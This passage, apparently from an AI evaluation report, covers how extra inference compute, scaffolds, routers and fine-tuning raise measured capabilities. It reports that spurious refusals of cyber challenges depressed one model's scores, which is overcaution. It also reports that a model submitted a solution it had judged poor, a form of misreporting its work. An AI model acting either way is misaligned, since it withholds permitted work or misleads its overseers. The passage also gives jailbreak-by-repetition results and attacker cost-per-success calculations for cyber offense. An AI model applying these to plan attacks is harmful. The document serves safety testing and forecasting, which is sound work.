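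One exception supports this explanation. Repeated attempts jailbroke Llama 3 8B Instruct on all 159 harmful prompts within the attempt limit, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the decline in the attacks' average failure rate. As the theory predicts, that rate fell faster than any power law.

The very hard tasks are the ones that matter to a safety tester. In the Beta example, a tester who makes ten attempts at each task will fail every attempt on 55% of them. A user who makes 100 attempts at each will solve more than 60% of the tasks that seemed impossible to the tester.

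### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts at every task takes a lot of compute, so several teams have tried to predict pass@k for large k from a small sample. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious method, extending a straight line fitted to pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, is unreliable. In the paper's tests, this method often predicted success rates above 100%. One problem is that the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. The errors also differ in size from point to point, and pass@k may not yet follow a power law at small k.

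They instead estimate how p varies between tasks, assuming a beta distribution and choosing the α and β that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. A task with no successes still contributes information, since it suggests that p is low without proving that it is zero. They also spend the sampling budget unevenly, because the hardest tasks determine the score at large k. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts.

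Kazdan and colleagues tested this on coding problems, MATH problems and harmful prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts each. They used a small part of the record to predict success at up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were the closest to the true values across models and datasets, while an earlier estimator by Schaeffer and colleagues was consistently too low for large k. The preprint *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the same distribution to answers cut off at six lengths, from 128 to 4,096 tokens. It also warns that putting the average p into the formula for a single task can overstate pass@k, as the left-hand column of the table above does.

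The method has two limits that matter for forecasting. It assumes that attempts are independent and have the same p, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failures. It also can't estimate probabilities below about 1 in 10,000 from the record, while a company with hundreds of millions of users needs to know about much rarer events.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

Agents learn from failures within an attempt, so measuring what they can do requires long runs. The fullest set of such measurements comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity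 benchmarks, which covered an overlapping set of models.

All the models used the same simple scaffold, with three changes that let them spend more:

- The total budget was 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, which the researchers put at 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. It counts everything the model reads as well as what it writes.
- When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on from the summary. This is context compaction, and it lets a run continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once.
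- The model could submit up to 999 answers. A second model stopped the run after three or more submissions in a row that meant the same thing.

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. A task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer.

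The next table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the study's level. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest. The last column is a new calculation that divides the gain by the size of the budget increase, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
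|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

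McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench. The new TerminalBench budget was only 1.4 times the highest usual one, yet scores rose by 1.3 points, a fairly steep rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget. That rate is uncertain because it comes from such a short stretch of the curve, but all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same work, also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

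The spread in gains between models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam was nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath subset had only 12 tasks, each worth about 8 percentage points, so the average gain on it was between one and two extra tasks solved.

On the two cybersecurity benchmarks, models usually kept improving as they used more tokens. The first has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving on it at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. Three of five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens. A model counted as improving if it gained at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar.

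### How much feedback and fresh starts add

Letting the model resubmit improved results on every benchmark, whether or not it was told if its submission was correct. The first two numeric columns below show the gain in points from the first submission to the best total reached. The last two compare one long run with ten short runs that share the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Resubmitting without feedback | Resubmitting with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
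|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Feedback added 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can keep proposing short answers until one is right. It added 2 to 4 points on the other benchmarks, and of these gains only the one on SWE-Bench Pro was statistically significant. These results understate how much an actor who can't check answers would lose, because a run without feedback still gets credit for a correct answer that the model later abandons. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and didn't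 fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

The figures for ten short runs are pass@10, so they too assume that someone picks the right run. On HealthBench, with the graded score converted to pass or fail, a single run stopped improving almost at once, yet ten separate runs added 28 points. A doctor would have to recognise the best of the ten answers to benefit. Separate runs helped much less on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a software project, because each run needs many tokens to make progress. Splitting the tokens across ten runs became worthwhile only at 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench.

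### Newer models and longer runs

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they could analyse this way, reliability improved on all but HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, most of the gain in reach came from harder tasks.

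Testing with a fixed compute budget can understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's. The clearest example is FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early while later models mostly kept improving. But newer models gained less from fresh starts on all five main benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they more often succeeded the first time. These trends are only suggestive, since they come from six models. For forecasting, a curve of performance against compute measured on one model is a poor guide to another, even from the same company.

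AISI's cybersecurity tests give a better idea of how much a low token cap can understate an agent's ability. Testers often summarise that ability as a time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. AISI finds that, for the best current models, the horizon at 80% reliability is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million, so twenty times the tokens gave about seven times the horizon. The horizon also appears to grow faster from year to year when the cap is higher.

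Extending that relationship further would be risky. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI, so the 14-hour figure is already longer than any task the agents attempted. Some of the latest models succeed on nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the suite can no longer measure those models well.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI measured the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, though with a lot of variation. As a rule of thumb, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If a test has a fixed token cap, agents will therefore run out on the longest tasks first, and these may be the most dangerous. For example, The Last Ones would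 take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### What the money buys in attack and defence

Token counts are a poor measure of who can afford an attack, because one model's tokens can cost many times as much as another's. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) set budgets in dollars instead. It tested attack on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and defense on BOTS v1, in which an agent searches the logs of two attacks on a company and answers 31 questions about what happened. Most models could spend up to $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then replayed the records of the runs as if the limit had been $0.80.

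On Cybench, a larger budget clearly helped some models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% of the challenges within $0.80 and 74.4% within the full budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had already solved 91.5% within $0.80. The agents didn't know their budgets, and might have done better at $0.80 if they had been told to economise.

On BOTS, the agents that spent the most were not the best. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for $28.80 in total, while DeepSeek v4 Pro earned 77.8% for $71.82. The same model can still benefit from a larger budget. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points when its spending limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10. But doubling the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash to $4.20 added 0.9 points, well within the margin of error, though some of its runs had hit a separate limit on the number of messages. Kassianik and colleagues explain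 that extra money on Cybench pays for more exploration and recovery from false starts, while on BOTS it often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important clue.

The BOTS questions have been public for years, which may also flatten the curve, because a model that memorized an answer in training doesn't need much compute to give it. Given only the questions and no access to the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%.

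Refusals affected scores more than budget did in some of these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the Cybench challenges and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may also have changed. The early failures were largely what METR calls spurious, and a curve of score against budget fitted to them would have been useless for forecasting.

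### From a curve to a forecast

Testers don't need separate runs for each budget. They can make long runs, note how many tokens each success took, and read off the score at any lower limit. For cyber tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, finds that success rises by roughly the same amount with every doubling of the budget. In the middle of the range, a straight line on a logarithmic scale is therefore a reasonable first model:

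score at budget B = score at budget B₀ + b × log₁₀(B / B₀)

Here b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. In AISI's example, a model succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which implies a b of about 18. Runs with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. An actor who could pay $100 per attempt might use 500 million tokens and succeed on about 48% of tasks, and one who could pay $1,000 might succeed on about 66%.

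At $100,000, the same line gives an impossible 102%. The line must bend before that point, but the data below 50 million tokens don't show where. An S-shaped curve avoids impossible values but doesn't solve this problem. Stopping the tests at 10 million tokens would have missed successes on about 8% of AISI's tasks, which were solved only in runs that used between 10 and 50 million. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but lists whether this is possible at all as an open question.

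The calculation also assumes that the actor puts all the money into one long attempt, which is often wasteful. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget per attempt, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can check the result should stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start again.

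In that case the formula for pass@k applies. If a run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, then with D dollars:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(D/c)

For instance, if a run costs $10 and works 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average. Someone with $1,000 to spend on one target can make 100 attempts and has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who looked only at the 5% would greatly underestimate the danger. For a whole set of tasks, the forecaster has to average over the different values of p, as in the Beta example.

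If the price of running a model falls by a factor of f, the same budget buys f times as many tokens and the score rises by b × log₁₀(f). When b is 18, a fall to a third of the price adds about 9 points, and a fall to a tenth adds 18. On SWE-Bench Pro, where b is about 1, a tenfold fall adds only about 1 point. Errors in a price forecast therefore affect the predicted score much more when b is large.

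Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.6% on Cybench at $0.80 and 74.4% at $2.10. If the model became 62% cheaper to run, $0.80 would buy what $2.10 bought in the tests, and its score at $0.80 would rise to 74.4%. This estimate doesn't extrapolate beyond the measured scores.

This forecast depends on the price of running the same model, which cheaper chips, more efficient serving software and competition between hosting companies can all lower. The price of reaching a given benchmark score usually falls faster, because users can switch to newer and smaller models that do as well. A forecaster who used that price here would count progress in models as overhang. The price of an attack by any available model is still worth knowing, but it belongs on the diagonal of the grid in the first section, not in the left-hand column.

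### Where the curves flatten

A curve can flatten because more thinking doesn't help with the task. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and suspects that they help less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. The HealthBench results fit this suspicion, since every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Feedback is also slow in much laboratory biology, so the steep curves seen in cybersecurity may not appear there.

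A model's score can also level off because it has solved nearly everything in the test. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it was still improving at 100 million tokens. A later version levelled off on The Last Ones after completing most of the steps, while the much weaker Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing few. Only a harder test could show whether the stronger model would gain more from extra compute.

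The test's own rules sometimes limit the gains from more compute. Of McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath runs without feedback, 94% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 6% because it ran out of tokens. A different prompt or a fresh start might have helped some of the repeating runs make progress. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole token budget. Where nobody can check the answers, the limit may be the method of choosing among them. Brown and colleagues found that voting and reward models stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers to problems that earlier ones had not solved.

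## Gains from tools, scaffolds and multi-agent systems

An agent depends on its scaffold to open the files it needs and to keep a record of what it has tried. If it can't do both, a larger budget is of little use. A better scaffold can raise a score by more than a larger budget does, but the gain is harder to forecast because a change in design, unlike a change in budget, can't be expressed as a single number.

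### One task, step by step

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that prints dates a day early for some users. A typical scaffold works through the task like this:

1. It assembles a prompt from the fault report, a list of tools, instructions for using them and often the remaining budget. Without this information, a model may misjudge its situation. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, by offering more help to a user who did not exist.
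2. It carries out tool calls. The model can only write text, so it writes a request to search the program for date functions, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the result. The model can then work with files it has never seen, and leave to ordinary code the exact calculations that it might get wrong.
3. It manages memory. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the history each time, and shorten or summarise that history when it gets too long. If the scaffold does this badly, the agent may repeat repairs that have already failed.
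4. It handles errors. If the first repair stops the program from starting, the scaffold returns the error message and lets the model try again. It also resends requests that time out.
5. It checks the work, by running the program's tests or by asking another copy of the model to review the change. This catches repairs that look right but aren't.
6. It ends the run when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. Some models submit too early. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its own four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

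Scaffolds differ mainly in how much they add to this loop. ReAct, one of METR's two standard scaffolds, does little more than let the model act, see the result and act again. METR's other scaffold, Triframe, is a small multi-agent system. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action, which protects the run from a single bad proposal. Anthropic's Claude Code is a simple loop whose main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps.

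### Two ways to remember a game

Memory alone can greatly raise a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to summarise long conversations. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer. The last column is a new calculation.

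| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gain did not come from extra compute. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098. On games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total. The table probably understates its advantage at the higher settings, because its scores are all so close to 100%.

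OpenAI had already traced the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

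Keeping the reasoning made the model spend less time on each action and follow more coherent strategies. Compaction preserved what the model had learned earlier in the game. Together, the two settings raised the score to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later result with Astra supports the same conclusion.

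ARC Prize treats the Standard scores as comparable across models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide what to write down. OpenAI recommends comparing models with reasoning retained, since it trains them that way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

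Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. When both used the Standard harness, Astra, the newer model, led by 55 points. The Provider Adapter accounted for the other 37 points of the gap.

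Those 37 points belong to the nowcast, as defined in the first section, because they required no new techniques. OpenAI was already using both settings in its products when Astra came out. A tester who ran only the Standard harness on the day of release would have missed that gain.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize regards the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. The example is relevant to forecasting because it shows that a strong model can build part of its own scaffold during a task.

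### How much coding scaffolds differ

The differences are usually smaller when every scaffold already has the basics. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, changing the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch considers the scaffold the largest single influence on overall results on such tests, especially for weaker models. For comparison, an open model's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and sampling settings, a spread that could be due to chance.

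Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best models can do. Safety testers need results that show this, but most published scores come from standard scaffolds.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in its scores around then does not necessarily mean that models improved. It also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Anthropic found that agents could solve tasks under generous limits on computing resources that they could not solve under tight ones, so two scaffolds tested on different machines may score differently for reasons unrelated to their design.

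Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on several agent benchmarks, usually testing each model with both a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which they compare with roughly two years of falling prices. After they controlled for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did.

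The effects also differed between models. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, another specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On most of the benchmarks, switching scaffolds substantially changed how the models ranked. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a scaffold's gain on one model will carry over to another.

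These results depend heavily on the baseline, a general scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look even better, and that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks.

METR, by contrast, found no clear gain from using Claude Code instead of ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5, or Codex instead of Triframe with GPT-5. It compared the time horizons reached with each scaffold, then repeatedly resampled the results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may well be slightly worse. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other models either.

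A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain this, because raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. But METR used somewhat rough versions of the commercial scaffolds, and thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might help moderately. Companies also design these scaffolds for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

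Both sets of results make sense if most large gains come from fixing a specific defect. ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning, and retaining it greatly improved performance. ReAct already gives the model its tools and the results of its actions, so a more elaborate scaffold has less to fix. Testers should therefore look for what is blocking the model before trying more complicated designs.

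Adding agents does not reliably help. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe's advisers and raters, while Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop. Goemans and colleagues, who expect complex systems to help more as models improve, cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. The case shows that capable attackers build such systems, but it doesn't measure how much the scaffold improved the model's performance.

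### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Designing a scaffold takes skill, and models can increasingly do it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the August 2026 study mentioned in the first section, a "builder" model wrote a scaffold for a weaker "target" model, mainly GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks about what characters in a story know, believe or want.

Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers for testing and revising its scaffold, and the hidden test had 3,900 questions. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% correctly, averaged over the four benchmarks, and the larger GPT-5.4 answered 61.9%. With a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat its score without one. The best run used a scaffold built by GPT-5.5 and reached 91.2%.

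GPT-5.4-mini could also write useful scaffolds for itself. When the builders worked in Codex, its own scaffolds added 17 points over three runs, while those from other models added 31 points over six. The gap was smaller in Cursor, a coding tool from another company, where its own scaffolds added 22 points and those from other models added 27.

The 31-point average combines gains of about 41 points with GPT-5.5 in Codex as the builder and about 22 with the coding model Codex-5.3, as inferred from the published averages. The smaller gain is not much more than GPT-5.4-mini got from building its own scaffold. Scaffolds also scored higher when the builder reasoned more. As Claude Opus 4.7's effort setting rose from low to extra-high, its scaffolds' scores rose from 71.1% to 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6%. How often a builder tested its scaffold on the sample questions made almost no difference.

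These results fit the idea, raised in the first section, that an old open-weight model could keep improving as newer models write scaffolds for it. The support is only indirect, because the study compared builders available at about the same time and did not follow an old model for several years.

The study also shows that a higher score need not mean the builder elicited more capability from the target. The best scaffolds moved much of the reasoning into ordinary code, and scores tended to be higher when code answered a larger share of the questions without calling the target (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, code written by Opus 4.7 answered practically every question and scored 87.9%. The target, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed almost nothing to that result, and replacing it with a far weaker model would have left the score about the same.

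BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, makes this especially easy because its questions depend on whether a character saw something change, which simple rules can often detect from the text. *AI4AI at Test-Time* also tested five builders on a stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96% of that model's average gain came from BigToM. The table shows BigToM separately from the other benchmarks for these five builders. The last column is a new calculation.

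| Target | Score without a scaffold | Gain on BigToM, in points | Average gain on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 39 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 42 | 1 |

GPT-5.4-mini's gain therefore extends beyond one benchmark. Almost none of Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain remains, and the scaffold lowered its score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Extra rules and prompts can cause a strong model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

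Harder reasoning was also more difficult to turn into code. On questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, the accuracy of the eight best scaffolds fell from 99.9% at the simplest level to 70.0% at the deepest.

To help interpret results like these, forecasters could rerun the scaffold with a much weaker model in place of the intended one. If the score hardly changes, it comes mainly from the scaffold's code. An attacker who has the code still has the ability, but the result is weak evidence of how much the intended model can gain on tasks that don't follow such regular patterns.

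Later builders also have limited room to improve scores on these tests, because a scaffold designed by people had already raised GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9%, slightly above the best automated run. The forecast therefore covers only the remaining 6 points or so, and the nowcast covers the rest of the gap. Better builders would matter more on tasks where nobody has designed a good scaffold by hand.

### What a perfect router would achieve

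Another kind of system sends each question to whichever of several models is most likely to answer it correctly. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much a perfect router could gain. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and compared the best single model with an "oracle", which always chooses the model with the highest chance of success. If μ(n, l) is the chance that model l answers question n correctly, then:

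score of the perfect router = average over all n of the highest μ(n, l)

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each chance, and choosing the highest estimate favours models that got lucky. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this bias, which inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. After the correction, the perfect router made 54% fewer errors than the best single model. If it could also choose the best answer after seeing several from every model, it made 82% fewer errors, the figure in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance".

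The gains look smaller in percentage points. Without the choice among finished answers, the average score rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so errors fell by a little over a third. The 54% figure is higher because it averages the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark, which can be large where there were few errors to begin with. A rise from 97.4% to 99.5% on one set of Python exercises counts as an 80% reduction, while a larger rise on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 40.8% to 49.0%, counts as only 14%.

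The perfect router is an upper bound because it uses information that a real router doesn't have, namely which model answers each question correctly. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and at least one of them is right on 92. A perfect router scores 92%. A real router has only the questions to go on. If nothing in their wording shows which model will be right, it does no better than chance on the 24 questions that only one model gets right. It gets 12 of those on average, plus the 68 that both models get right, and so scores 80%, the same as either model alone.

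Real routers perform roughly like this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four routers on 15 models. On a mix of easy benchmarks, the best single model scored 92.3% and the oracle scored 96.7%. One learned router captured 9% of that difference, with a margin of error that included zero, and two others did worse than the best single model. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, it sent every question to the best single model, so it gained nothing. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, did not beat the best single model. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods and found that many reached the same accuracy, well below the oracle's.

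Chen also gives a simple limit for any router, vote or other method that returns one of the models' own answers. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, then:

highest possible score = 1 − β

highest possible gain = share the best single model gets wrong − β

In the test above, the best model got 7.7% wrong and all 15 models failed on 3.3%, so the largest possible gain was 4.4 points. Even with 67 models, all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The shared failure rates are rough because they rest on only 16 and 17 questions.

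The limit does not apply to multi-agent systems whose agents combine partial results into a new answer. The 82% figure assumes a judge that is free and never wrong, so, like pass@k, it is realistic only where answers are easy to check.

If an old model's difficult questions were routed to a newer one, the measured overhang would also include progress in models. Fowler and colleagues' results are therefore more useful for estimating what somebody with access to many models could do than for estimating a single model's overhang.

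### Why past gains are a poor guide

Testers can forecast the gains from extra inference by extending a curve, because they know how many tokens the model used. Scaffolds have no comparable measure of input. More code does not reliably help, since a scaffold's length was only weakly related to its score in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. Counting features would not work either, because one memory setting may help more than a team of helper agents.

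Improvements also arrive suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and earlier scores with the official harness would not have predicted that. Good ideas then spread quickly. Goemans and colleagues note that once people know how a scaffold is built, anyone can use it, unlike a proprietary model. The software behind Claude Code accidentally became public in March 2026, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A graph of the best available scaffold's performance may therefore show long flat stretches and a few sudden jumps, and the latest jump is little help in predicting the date or size of the next.

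Developers also build successful techniques into later models. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting the scaffold to the model, although they can't tell from their data whether this causes Claude Code's high scores. If a new model already does what a scaffold once did, the scaffold's measured gain falls for that model but remains for older ones. Repeated measurements that always use the newest model could therefore show shrinking gains even while an older model's overhang grows.

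It is unclear how much more models can gain from better scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues consider it possible that the field will soon settle on the best existing designs and make little progress afterwards. They expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but they have too little data over time to tell. METR found that Claude Code and ReAct performed about equally well on long software tasks, which fits the first possibility for such tasks. However, results on ARC-AGI-3 show that testers can still overlook a very large gain.

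### What can be forecast instead

A tester can measure how much one model's scores vary across many scaffolds. Suppose the scores of reasonable designs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of three designs will average about 3 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 10 points above it. A tester who tries three scaffolds should therefore expect the public to do about 7 points better after trying 100. This estimate doesn't require predicting new ideas, but it assumes that later designs are similar in quality to the first ones, so it is closer to a minimum than a full forecast.

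The best score in such a test will usually be somewhat too high, for the same reason that Fowler and colleagues had to correct their oracle. If ten equally good scaffolds each have an independent random error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 3 points better than it is. The tester should run the winner again on new tasks before using its score.

The rate of new records for a fixed model shows whether scaffold designs are getting better. If each new scaffold's score were a random draw from the same distribution, the chance that the nth one sets a record would be 1/n. The first ten designs would produce about three records, counting the first, and the next 90 only about two more. A faster rate would suggest that the designs are improving. This test requires continuing to run the same old model on the same tasks and recording failed designs as well as successful ones, but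 public leaderboards rarely do either.

Automated search for scaffolds could provide the most useful data, because the researcher controls how much effort goes into it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* describes two such methods. In ADAS, one agent searches for better agent designs written as code. Meta-Harness searches for scaffolds using the code, records and scores of earlier attempts. A forecaster could fix an old open-weight model and a hidden set of tasks, have each new builder model design a scaffold for the old model on the same budget, and plot the old model's score against the builder's release date. A second series could keep the builder fixed and increase its budget.

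The results for Opus 4.7 are an early example of the second series, rising more than 14 points from the lowest effort setting to the highest. But the settings are only labels, such as "low" and "extra high", so the results can't yet be plotted as a curve. Recording the tokens or dollars spent on each search would provide a measurable input for scaffolds, at least for the part of the work that models do.

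## Gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Unlike scaffolds and larger budgets, further training changes a model's weights. The gain is easier to forecast if the model already shows traces of the ability before the further training, so how well these gains can be forecast depends largely on whether models usually show such traces.

### What training does to the output

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example answers, called demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to make them more probable. The quantity to minimise is:

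loss = −(average of log p(y | x) over the demonstrations)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. With enough training, the model's answers resemble the demonstrations, so the source of the demonstrations matters a lot. People can write them, a program can pick them from the model's own attempts, or a stronger model can supply them (distillation).

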